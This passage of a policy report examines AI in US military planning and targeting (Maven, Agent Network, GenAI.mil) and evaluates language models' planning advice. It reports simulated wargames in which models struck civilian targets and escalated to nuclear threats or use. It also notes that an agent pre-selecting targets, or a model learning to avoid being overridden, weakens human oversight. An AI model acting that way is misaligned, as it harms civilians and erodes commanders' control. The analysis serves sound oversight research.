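Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to combat forces. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The project produced a software platform called the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces how the platform became a standard purchase. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the Pentagon added work on the platform to that contract in the autumn. On 9 March 2026, the deputy defense secretary announced in a memo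 that the platform would become a program of record, a formally approved program in the Pentagon's budget. For 2027, the department requested $2.3 billion for the platform and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

Maven shows intelligence, sensor data and the positions of friendly forces on one map. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision software draws yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. When a user selects one, an algorithm proposes and ranks the available means of striking it. The user can compare these by time, distance and fuel, then order the strike from the same screen. Maven can thus go from describing a situation to recommending how to strike a target in a few clicks, without a language model.

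Palantir provides the language models through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One of the platform's tools answers questions about uploaded documents, and another provides interactive assistants. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and advances parts of the chosen plan in the same interface. CSIS notes that the demonstration showed planned capabilities, so it is better evidence of Palantir's aims than of current practice.

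US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, has used a tool simply to describe events. According to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, data specialists built tools in Maven during the war with Iran, including one that let the commander ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours. In about 15 seconds it produced a summary of movements and late arrivals that had previously taken a small team hours to prepare. The likely danger is that the summary leaves something out, such as a late ship. The people who used to compile it by hand might have noticed a gap in the data.

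Maven is also displacing the tools that staffs might check it against. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. Moving detections between systems by hand was slow and introduced mistakes, but each transfer also gave a person a reason to look at the target. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors those transfers caught or caused.

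CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It reports that in exercises during 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. An anonymous official credited language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. These figures support the claim about speed better than the claim about rigor and judgment, because neither measures how often Maven's users rejected a bad target.

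NATO allies use Maven too, according to CSIS. The alliance has also run its own trials. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, held in November 2025 to assess language models across the tasks of professional wargaming. The experiment did not involve a purchase. Scale AI, which has an interest in presenting Europe as behind, says European defence ministries have experimented heavily with language models but put few into operational use.

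### Agent Network

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, can work without being given a task, unlike Thunderforge and Maven's assistants, which mostly need one. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the work with three regional commands, and the named companies are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer firm led by veterans. MeriTalk lists operational planning and predictive targeting among the uses.

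An agent that monitors the river gauge all night has an advantage over a model that only answers questions, because it could prevent the omission error in which nobody notices the water rising. But the commander then sees the options before she has formed her own view, or even asked a question.

The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That fits the role of listing options if "select" means making the final choice. But an agent that finds three hundred possible targets and presents three has selected targets in the ordinary sense, and the commander then chooses from those three. The announcement doesn't explain how agents choose what to present, or whether they rank the options.

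A planning tool can produce options within seconds, but checking them may still take twenty minutes, because someone has to find the photograph, call the unit nearest the target and ask the legal adviser. As the tool gets faster, checking takes up a larger share of the total time, so it becomes an obvious place to save more time.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* found enthusiasm for agents across the Pentagon and doubts about control. An intelligence security official outside the programme said many offices were starting to deploy agents, but acknowledged that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Illia Pashkov, a technology company founder, had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worried more about a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call" than about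 an incompetent one.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a portal to commercial language models that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It first offered Google's Gemini. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million users, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a Pentagon poster in the style of the Uncle Sam recruiting posters, with the words "I want YOU to use AI".

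Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the portal on 31 August. The models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, so staff should not enter a classified crossing plan. Officials expect ChatGPT to help with document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The tool has no fixed role, since the same user can ask it to summarize a road survey, rank three supply routes or write a finished memo. That user is also the first person to judge the result.

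Some pressure to use these tools comes from superiors. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that one official told DefenseScoop that staff may not bring a product to the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn a new skill. The rule makes staff consult a model but leaves them free to reject its advice, so the model can still be advisory. The rule's effect depends on when staff consult the model. Officers who write a supply plan before asking the model to criticize it have a view of their own to defend, which they lack if they start by asking the model for a plan.

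The number of users doesn't show how they treat the output. In the civilian datasets discussed earlier, people leaned towards rejecting AI advice and were poor at telling which advice to reject. A poster campaign may well make users more willing to accept advice, but it seems unlikely to help them tell good advice from bad.

### The dispute with Anthropic and the change of models

Until 2026 the language models inside Maven came from Anthropic, the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks. Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's model, under a partnership announced in November 2024, and the Pentagon signed a wider contract with Anthropic in July 2025. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out while renegotiating that contract. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded language allowing "any lawful use" and the removal of restrictions it had previously accepted on mass domestic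 surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

Anthropic refused. The Pentagon argued that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes, without a supplier's constraints. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products used in their defence work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic sued. Vincent reported that in late August a federal district judge called the designation and related actions "illegal and baseless". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied in September that the department had made the designation under two laws. A separate case was before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which had not issued a preliminary injunction. Michael expected a ruling within a month or two and considered the designation still in force.

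Apart from the quarrel, Michael also justified the change on the grounds that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, which might have fallen behind its rivals. On 10 September he said the move away from Anthropic was about 90% complete. Maven had switched months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. The Pentagon had apparently not announced by early December that the move was complete.

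Anthropic's two restrictions would still have allowed Claude to recommend a target or a crossing site to an officer who then decides. The company's models were already supporting Maven when the dispute began. The court case will not settle how much influence a model's advice should have, whoever wins.

The migration also affects reliance in a more practical way, because people learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses. After some months with one model, an engineer may know that it interprets maps well but overestimates how fast troops can build a bridge. A new model will have different weaknesses, even though the interface may look exactly the same.

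The earlier calculation for the selective officer gives a sense of the possible loss. She reached 88.3% accuracy with a model that was right 85% of the time. We can now replace that model with one that is right 90% of the time, again assuming that its errors are independent of hers.

| After the change to a better model | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| She can still tell good advice from bad as well as before | 90.2% |
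| She accepts everything | 90.0% |
| She follows it in 62.5% of disagreements, as before, but no longer knows which | 82.5% |

In the last row, the model has improved by five points, but her decisions are almost six points worse. These rates are invented, and no published test seems to have measured the effect in a headquarters. If officers are as poor at spotting bad advice as the people in the civilian datasets, they have little skill to lose, so a more accurate model would probably help them from the first day.

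As evidence that the change went well, Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both". He has an interest in the move looking successful, and his remarks cover only preference and speed. It would be more useful to test the old and new models on the same past planning problems and show users where the new one fails before it goes live.

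Headquarters may need to do this often, given the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models. CSIS also reports Palantir's claim that its software can work with many models. A choice of suppliers protects the armed forces if a company falls behind or stops supplying them. Switching models also gives users less time to learn when each one is wrong.

### What buyers require of vendors

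The public documents contain very little about the features that most affect how much users rely on these tools. The Pentagon planned to extend Thunderforge across the US military if it met expectations (DefenseScoop, 2025), but Scale's announcement of the contract doesn't specify any test it would have to pass. The Agent Network announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" without describing any of them. Neither announcement mentions how to display confidence, record overrides or train users. Unpublished contracts and test plans may cover all three.

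The vendor, Scale AI, has gone further than the buyers on confidence. It expects to give commanders "confidence-bound" courses of action backed by "probability-weighted analysis", but doesn't explain how anyone would check those probabilities. If a crossing succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulated runs, the tool may display 80%, but that is the success rate in the simulator. It will be too high if the real ground is softer than the simulator assumes. Buyers could ask in a contract for evidence that the tool is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, though wars supply few repeated cases to test this on.

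Scale also argues that its systems can cause harm through "wrong influence" as well as wrong answers, because a recommendation can cut deliberation short or redirect attention. It wants tools to record users' corrections and overrides and use them in updates. The proposal is sensible, and it is striking that it comes from a vendor and is absent from its customers' announcements. But a model that learns from overrides may learn to give advice that officers don't override, and the resulting plans could be better or only more persuasive.

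An investigator also needs more than a log of overrides, which records when the commander rejected the model's site but not whether she accepted the others after careful thought or without reading them. A commentary in The Cipher Brief urges procurement officers to demand that software log why it chose one course of action over another, but the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its choice.

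Maven has one explicit checking step, in which analysts validate the labels that computer vision puts on images. CSIS describes no equivalent for courses of action generated by a language model. Validating a plan would be much harder. An analyst can look at an image and see that a "rocket launcher" is a fuel truck, but the only conclusive test of a river-crossing plan is to carry it out.

Training has begun, but the known examples cover how to use the tools. A photograph published with Vincent's September report shows a Pentagon task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July 2026. Tadross and Jonker call for wider AI literacy and a list of the skills each military role needs. Neither the Hawaii training nor their proposal includes practice with advice that the instructor knows to be wrong, which would be the closest classroom exercise to the decision at the river.

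A buyer could also ask for a tool that prompts the officer to enter the site she favours before it shows its recommendation, then stores her answer with the model's advice and the final order. Entering her choice would take less than a minute, and it would give the army the record it needs to measure whether she relies on the model.

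## How good the models' planning advice is

The reliance calculations for the river crossing assumed an aid that picks the better of two sites 85% of the time. Nobody seems to have published such a figure for a language model's planning advice. Existing studies measure things that are easier to score, and most tested models that have since been replaced.

### Why plans are hard to score

When software labels a radar track as an enemy bomber, an investigator can usually find out afterwards from flight records or wreckage whether the label was right. A tester can also run the software on a thousand recorded tracks of known aircraft and count the mistakes.

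There is no such answer for a recommendation to cross at the centre site. The brigade crosses only once, so if it loses forty vehicles there, nobody learns how many it would have lost in the north. Luck can also make a sound plan fail or a poor one succeed, for instance if the enemy's guns have run out of ammunition. Two officers may also prefer different sites because one values speed and the other surprise, without either being mistaken.

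Testers therefore tend to rely on expert judgement, but experts disagree. For this reason, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, sets no correct answers. In one check, models could reject the listed options and propose their own action. The two experts who had written the scenarios then independently judged which listed option each of 40 proposals most resembled. Both matched the proposal to the model's usual answer in 20 cases, and only one did in another eight. So they disagreed at least a fifth of the time, even though they were judging only what a proposal amounted to, not whether it was a good idea.

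### Staff trials in 2025

In late May 2025 the US Army War College tried Donovan, a Scale AI product, in a week-long wargame at the secret level with staff officers from the Army's Northern Command. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that it failed at some basic staff work. When users asked for a movement time, Donovan produced a plausible figure instead of calculating one. It reasoned poorly about geography, which made its movement tables (schedules of which units move where and when) even less reliable. It also lost track of earlier rounds of work unless a user managed its memory.

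Such errors matter when planning a river crossing. Bridging trucks that are 60 kilometres away and move at 20 kilometres an hour need three hours to arrive. If the plan relies on a model's estimate of two hours, the infantry will wait at the river for an hour without a bridge.

Donovan did not improve after the game, according to Wilcox and Pfaff, because the programme that paid for its licences could not pay the vendor for further development. These faults therefore persisted partly because of how the software was procured.

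*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports a different kind of error in a second War College game, on 18 July 2025. Donovan, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, recommended a plan that looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the team took thirty minutes to notice. In another exercise that month, about a Chinese cyberattack, Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students finally proposed. It also never raised Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission is weak evidence for that, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and report no error counts or scores.

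The Small Wars Journal published a more favourable account of a wargame at the Army's staff college in November 2025. It reported that AI increased the amount of work done and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. Applying doctrine well is useful to a student, but the resulting plan may still not work.

The training company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a more controlled trial, reported in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025). Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, were asked to protect a simulated site by directing a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. The assistant used three OpenAI models. At the start, o1 wrote an overall plan, o1-mini turned it into a suggested next step whenever the situation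 changed, and GPT-4o answered typed questions. Each participant played four rounds, with and without the assistant and with either 5 or 14 threats.

| Threats | Outcome | Without assistant | With assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Investigated | 100% | 96% |
| 5 | Resolved | 80% | 76% |
| 14 | Investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| 14 | Resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |

The assistant made a statistically significant difference in only one row. With 14 threats, participants with the assistant investigated about two fewer than those without it. Price and colleagues describe overall performance as comparable, which is true of the threats participants resolved but somewhat understates the difference in how many they never investigated. One possible reason for that difference is that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, as measured by eye-tracking, and correspondingly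 less watching the site.

These figures reflect the advice, the screen layout and the users' inexperience together, so they don't measure the quality of the advice alone. The researchers did not score the advice for accuracy, but they read the logs and judged most suggestions credible, with some clear exceptions. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. It had no data on where units were, so it could rank threats only by their descriptions.

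In the trial, the assistant had read the files that set up the scenario, and users could get it to reveal threats that had not yet appeared. If a planning model has such advance information, a test will overstate how well it would perform in a war.

### Comparison with officers

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) scored language models against serving officers on ten battle scenarios with names, dates and places removed. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and the officers were two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels. For each battle, they all answered a fixed series of prompts, giving an assessment, opening moves, second-order effects, a response to an unexpected event and an analysis of the outcome.

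For each battle the researchers had listed about 30 facts, such as the loss of an objective or the late arrival of reserves. Precision (*P*) is the share of a participant's factual claims that were correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of the listed facts that the participant stated. The main score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Participant | F1 over ten battles |
| --- | --- |
| Best individual officer (a captain) | 0.893 |
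| Colonels, average | 0.879 |
| Captains, average | 0.877 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| o3 | 0.865 |
| Second lieutenants, average | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

Claude's precision was 0.920, which implies a recall of about 0.83, or about 25 of the 30 facts. It took an average of 56 seconds per battle, compared with about two hours and forty minutes for the second lieutenants. In a separate qualitative assessment, Claude was better than the officers at tracing how one event leads to others. The officers were better at judging terrain, including lines of sight and small features that the models missed.

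Two military annotators checked whether an answer contained particular facts, and agreed on 91% of them. They would probably agree much less often on whether a plan is good, because that question is much broader. But under this check, an officer could lose marks for devising a better plan than the original commander's and describing the different battle that would follow.

There are other reasons for caution. The scenarios came from a publisher of miniature wargames, and some of the "historical" battles never took place. One was a 1977 battle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany, so its winner must come from the game. Every participant correctly predicted the winner in all ten scenarios, which suggests that the outcomes were easy to guess. Each model answered five times, but the researchers scored only the fifth answer. They write in one place that they had fixed this rule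 in advance and in another that they chose the fifth answer because its reasoning was the most complete. If the second explanation is right, the models' scores are somewhat too high.

The study is reasonable evidence that models from early 2025 could analyse a battle described in writing about as fully as an officer could, but much weaker evidence about whether a brigade should adopt their plans.

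### Models acting alone in simulated crises

When there are no correct answers to compare against, researchers can also let models make the decisions in a simulation and count what they choose. This shows what the models tend to do when no staff or commander intervenes.

The first well-known studies used models from before 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Jensen and colleagues summarise three. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models playing invented nations escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, or just rerunning it, could change a model's decision.

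*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's method to the choice of targets. In each of 90 simulations, six copies of one model played six anonymous nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians, and striking them can be lawful. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp.

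| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes, but Llama and Gemini did on civilian strikes. Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a rough casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks on similar places. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after one decision would have missed this increase.

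Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of these, whereas random choice would have produced 42 strikes. The models thus mostly avoided civilian targets, though proposing such strikes even 1% of the time would be unacceptable in a staff officer. Drinkall acknowledges that offering 15 strikes among 30 actions may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human comparison group, and a real targeting cell would have a restricted target list and a legal adviser.

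Two studies from 2026 used newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

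Payne's results on deadlines are more relevant to planning. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a limit. Each figure comes from only a handful of games. Even so, a staff that tests a tool on problems without a deadline may learn little about the quality of its advice when there is one, as with a crossing that must happen before morning.

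Jensen and colleagues tested eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models recommended an option in each of 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the scenarios by country and wording and ran each version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

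Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models he tested, but Jensen and colleagues found behaviour consistent with it. Both tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models alone can't explain the difference. One test asked for a single recommendation, and the other put models into a long contest against an opponent who was also escalating. Neither test closely resembles a staff asking a model for three crossing plans.

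The benchmark's findings on consistency are easier to generalize. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Even a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time would be unanimous over five runs only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). But such a model would agree in at least four of the five runs 84% of the time, and the tested models did so only 67% of the time. They must therefore have been consistent on some questions and close to evenly split on others. A commander who asks once can't tell which kind of question she has asked, but asking five times in fresh sessions would give her some idea.

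However, consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. Restraint on one subject did not carry over to others. Claude never chose nuclear use but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A buyer can therefore learn little about a tool's supply plans by testing its strike recommendations.

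### Forecasting

Planning depends partly on forecasts, such as whether the river will rise or an enemy brigade will move tonight. Forecasts are easier to score than plans because they can eventually be checked against what happened, and newer systems have become much better at forecasting.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another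 test, but it relies on extrapolating from human forecasts made in 2024.

A good current system's estimate of whether the river will rise may therefore deserve about as much weight as a skilled human forecaster's. But an ordinary chatbot on an office portal may not forecast as well as the ten best bots in a tournament. The commander also needs conditional forecasts, such as her likely losses if she crosses in the north and if she crosses at the centre. She will cross at only one site, so no one can ever check the forecast for the other.

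### Which weaknesses remain

| Weakness | Models that showed it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing at calculations | Donovan, 2025 | Largely solved if the tool lets the model run code |
| Losing earlier work | Donovan, 2025 | Reduced by longer inputs and saved notes; no published repeat of the staff trial |
| Poor sense of ground | Donovan; o3, Claude 3.7 and R1 | Mapping software can supply distances; reading small terrain features not retested |
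| Ignoring resource limits, inventing units | GPT-4o | No published repeat with newer models |
| Strikes on civilian targets | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | No published repeat with newer models |
| Escalation | Models from before 2025 | Still present in both 2026 studies, in different forms |
| Different answers to the same question | Models from before 2025 | Still present in 2026, varying widely by model |
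| Weak forecasting | Bots of 2024 and 2025 | Best bots level with professionals |

The entry on calculation needs a qualification, because a current model can write and run a short program to calculate a movement table. A headquarters benefits only if its version of the tool allows this and has the right road data. Neither 2026 crisis study covers the leading models released this autumn, which may behave better or worse.

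Wilcox and Pfaff wrote that the War College would run another wargame in spring 2026 to set standards for evaluating these systems, but no results seem to be public. Scale AI, which has an incentive to be optimistic, concedes that AI wargaming pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and procurement.

Testers could make progress by scoring parts of a plan separately. Some questions have right answers, such as whether the approach road can bear the bridging trucks, how long the trucks will take, and whether the brigade owns the boats the plan requires. Several of the errors in the 2025 trials were on questions like these. Testers could count such errors across hundreds of past problems and publish an error rate for each model. Expert judges would then only have to choose between the plans that pass.

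## Telling users what to do versus describing the situation

A planning model can give prescriptive output, which names an action ("Cross at the centre site"), or descriptive output, which reports a condition and leaves the action to the user ("The far bank at the centre site is soft"). Researchers have compared the two since at least 1990, mostly with aids that gave one fixed message and could not answer questions.

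### Earlier decision aids

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people a simulated air-defence task in which they identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. A decision aid gave one group only the aircraft's identity, another only a recommended action, and a third both. The aid improved performance when it was right, but a wrong recommendation harmed performance more than a wrong identification alone.

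Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran a similar comparison with 27 airline pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane (the small wing at the back) in eight, and nowhere in four. Ice in either place can make an aircraft stall, but the correct responses are nearly opposite, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Nine pilots had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing the recommended response, and nine had neither. The displays were right 70% of the time.

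Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate, but were worse than no display when they were inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm when it came from the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, reports stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

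If those rates held across all the approaches, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would have stalled in about 39% of cases, more often than with no aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time just to match the stall rate without one. Descriptive output was therefore safer than commands but still risky. A trained pilot who reads "tailplane ice" knows what to do next, so a wrong description can lead her to the wrong action almost as directly as a wrong command.

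Bragg and colleagues concluded that a command may be better when the pilot has to respond at once, even if it occasionally leads to a wrong action, and that a status display may be better when a mistake would have serious consequences or when there is time to think. By this reasoning, a warning of incoming rockets should be a command to take cover, while a tool that helps a brigade choose a crossing site overnight should describe the sites.

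Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made this comparison in a simulated command task, in which 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. One form of automation organised the relevant information. Three others recommended decisions, ranging from a prioritised list of every option to a single best choice. The automation was right either 60% or 80% of the time. At 80%, its mistakes reduced accuracy more when it recommended decisions than when it only organised information, but at 60% there was no such difference.

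A likely explanation is that people check an aid less as it becomes more reliable. That would be a problem for language models, which are making fewer mistakes as they improve. The wording of their advice may then matter more, at least when they are wrong.

### A biased model on a crisis line

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to this question, which used an early language model. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts online in 2021. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose either to send medical help or to call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described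 him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to give bad advice on purpose, using only 2,000 short example sentences. It became much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. Another version treated the groups alike. Participants saw the output either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Each person saw only one model and one style. Other groups of clinicians and non-experts decided without AI.

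Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups were significantly more likely to do so when the biased model gave them recommendations, but the disparity disappeared when the same model gave them flags instead.

Adam and colleagues also measured how strongly a suggestion to call the police affected the decision, and reported the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the suggestion made no difference. If a clinician calls the police in 30% of cases when the model doesn't suggest it, her odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 2.82 raises them to 1.21, which corresponds to a probability of 55%, so she is about 1.8 times as likely to call, not 2.82 times.

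The last column of the table applies each ratio to that invented 30%. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Participants and model | Odds ratio, recommendation | Odds ratio, flag | Police calls, up or down from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 55% with recommendation, 27% with flag |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 54% with recommendation, 40% with flag |
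| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) | 62% with recommendation, 30% with flag |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 55% with recommendation, 34% with flag |

Clinical experience gave little protection against biased recommendations. Clinicians followed them about as readily as they followed unbiased ones.

The flag also removed most of the unbiased model's influence on non-experts and weakened its influence on clinicians. The ratio for clinicians fell from 2.74 to 1.57, although the two intervals overlap and the drop could be partly chance. An army that switched its tools from recommendations to descriptions should therefore expect officers to use less of both the good advice and the bad.

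The clinicians' results hint that they were selective rather than generally cautious. With flags, they responded to the unbiased model (1.57) but not to the biased one (0.87), which is the behaviour that scores well in the reliance calculations. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts that difference at the edge of statistical significance. Adam and colleagues' explanation is that the biased model suggested the police more often, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. The calls had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can measure influence and disparity but not accuracy.

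Differences in what was displayed may also explain part of the effect. The recommendation groups saw an explicit suggestion on every call, either for the police or for medical help. The flag groups saw a flag in place of the police suggestion and nothing in place of the medical one. People may have followed the flags less because the wording left the choice to them, or because one of the model's two outputs was not displayed. A cleaner test would display "no sign of violence" as prominently as the warning. The brigade has the same problem if its map marks dangerous crossing sites and leaves the others blank, because a blank could mean that the north site is safe or that nobody has assessed it.

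On the other hand, the flag and the recommendation carried nearly the same information. Participants had been told to call the police only if they expected violence, so a flag for violence implied that they should call. Such a small change in presentation made a large difference, which is good evidence that presentation matters, even if the experiment doesn't show which part of it does.

### Experiments with newer models

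No published experiment seems to have repeated this comparison with a current model that users can question. The closest experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o or a small open model, all since superseded, and showed people text prepared in advance.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some had no AI help. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, alone or with additional material. These recommendations were right 70% of the time. Another group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but saw no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes.

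The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before answering yes. In signal detection theory this threshold is the criterion, *c*:

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*H* is the share of real themes that a person reports, *F* is the share of absent themes that the person reports by mistake, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower criterion, *c*, means more yes answers, both right and wrong. The baseline estimate was 1.16, so people were reluctant to say yes. A plain recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

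A person with a moderate ability to tell the cases apart (*d′* = 1) would report 25% of the real themes and 5% of the absent ones with *c* at 1.16. With *c* at 0.82, the level for a recommendation with an explanation, she would report 37% and 9%. An intelligence analyst who shifted by the same amount would find more real enemy guns but would also mistake nearly twice as many empty fields for guns. Some commanders would accept that trade, but it should be their choice and not a side effect of how the screen presents advice.

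Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. The term is slightly strong, since the shift left accuracy unchanged and made overcautious people less cautious. The difference between evidence alone and a plain recommendation is also small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. The effect of adding an explanation is clearer. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

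Decisions based on evidence without a recommendation also took longer, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9. For a cell checking 300 possible targets, the extra time comes to more than an hour and a half.

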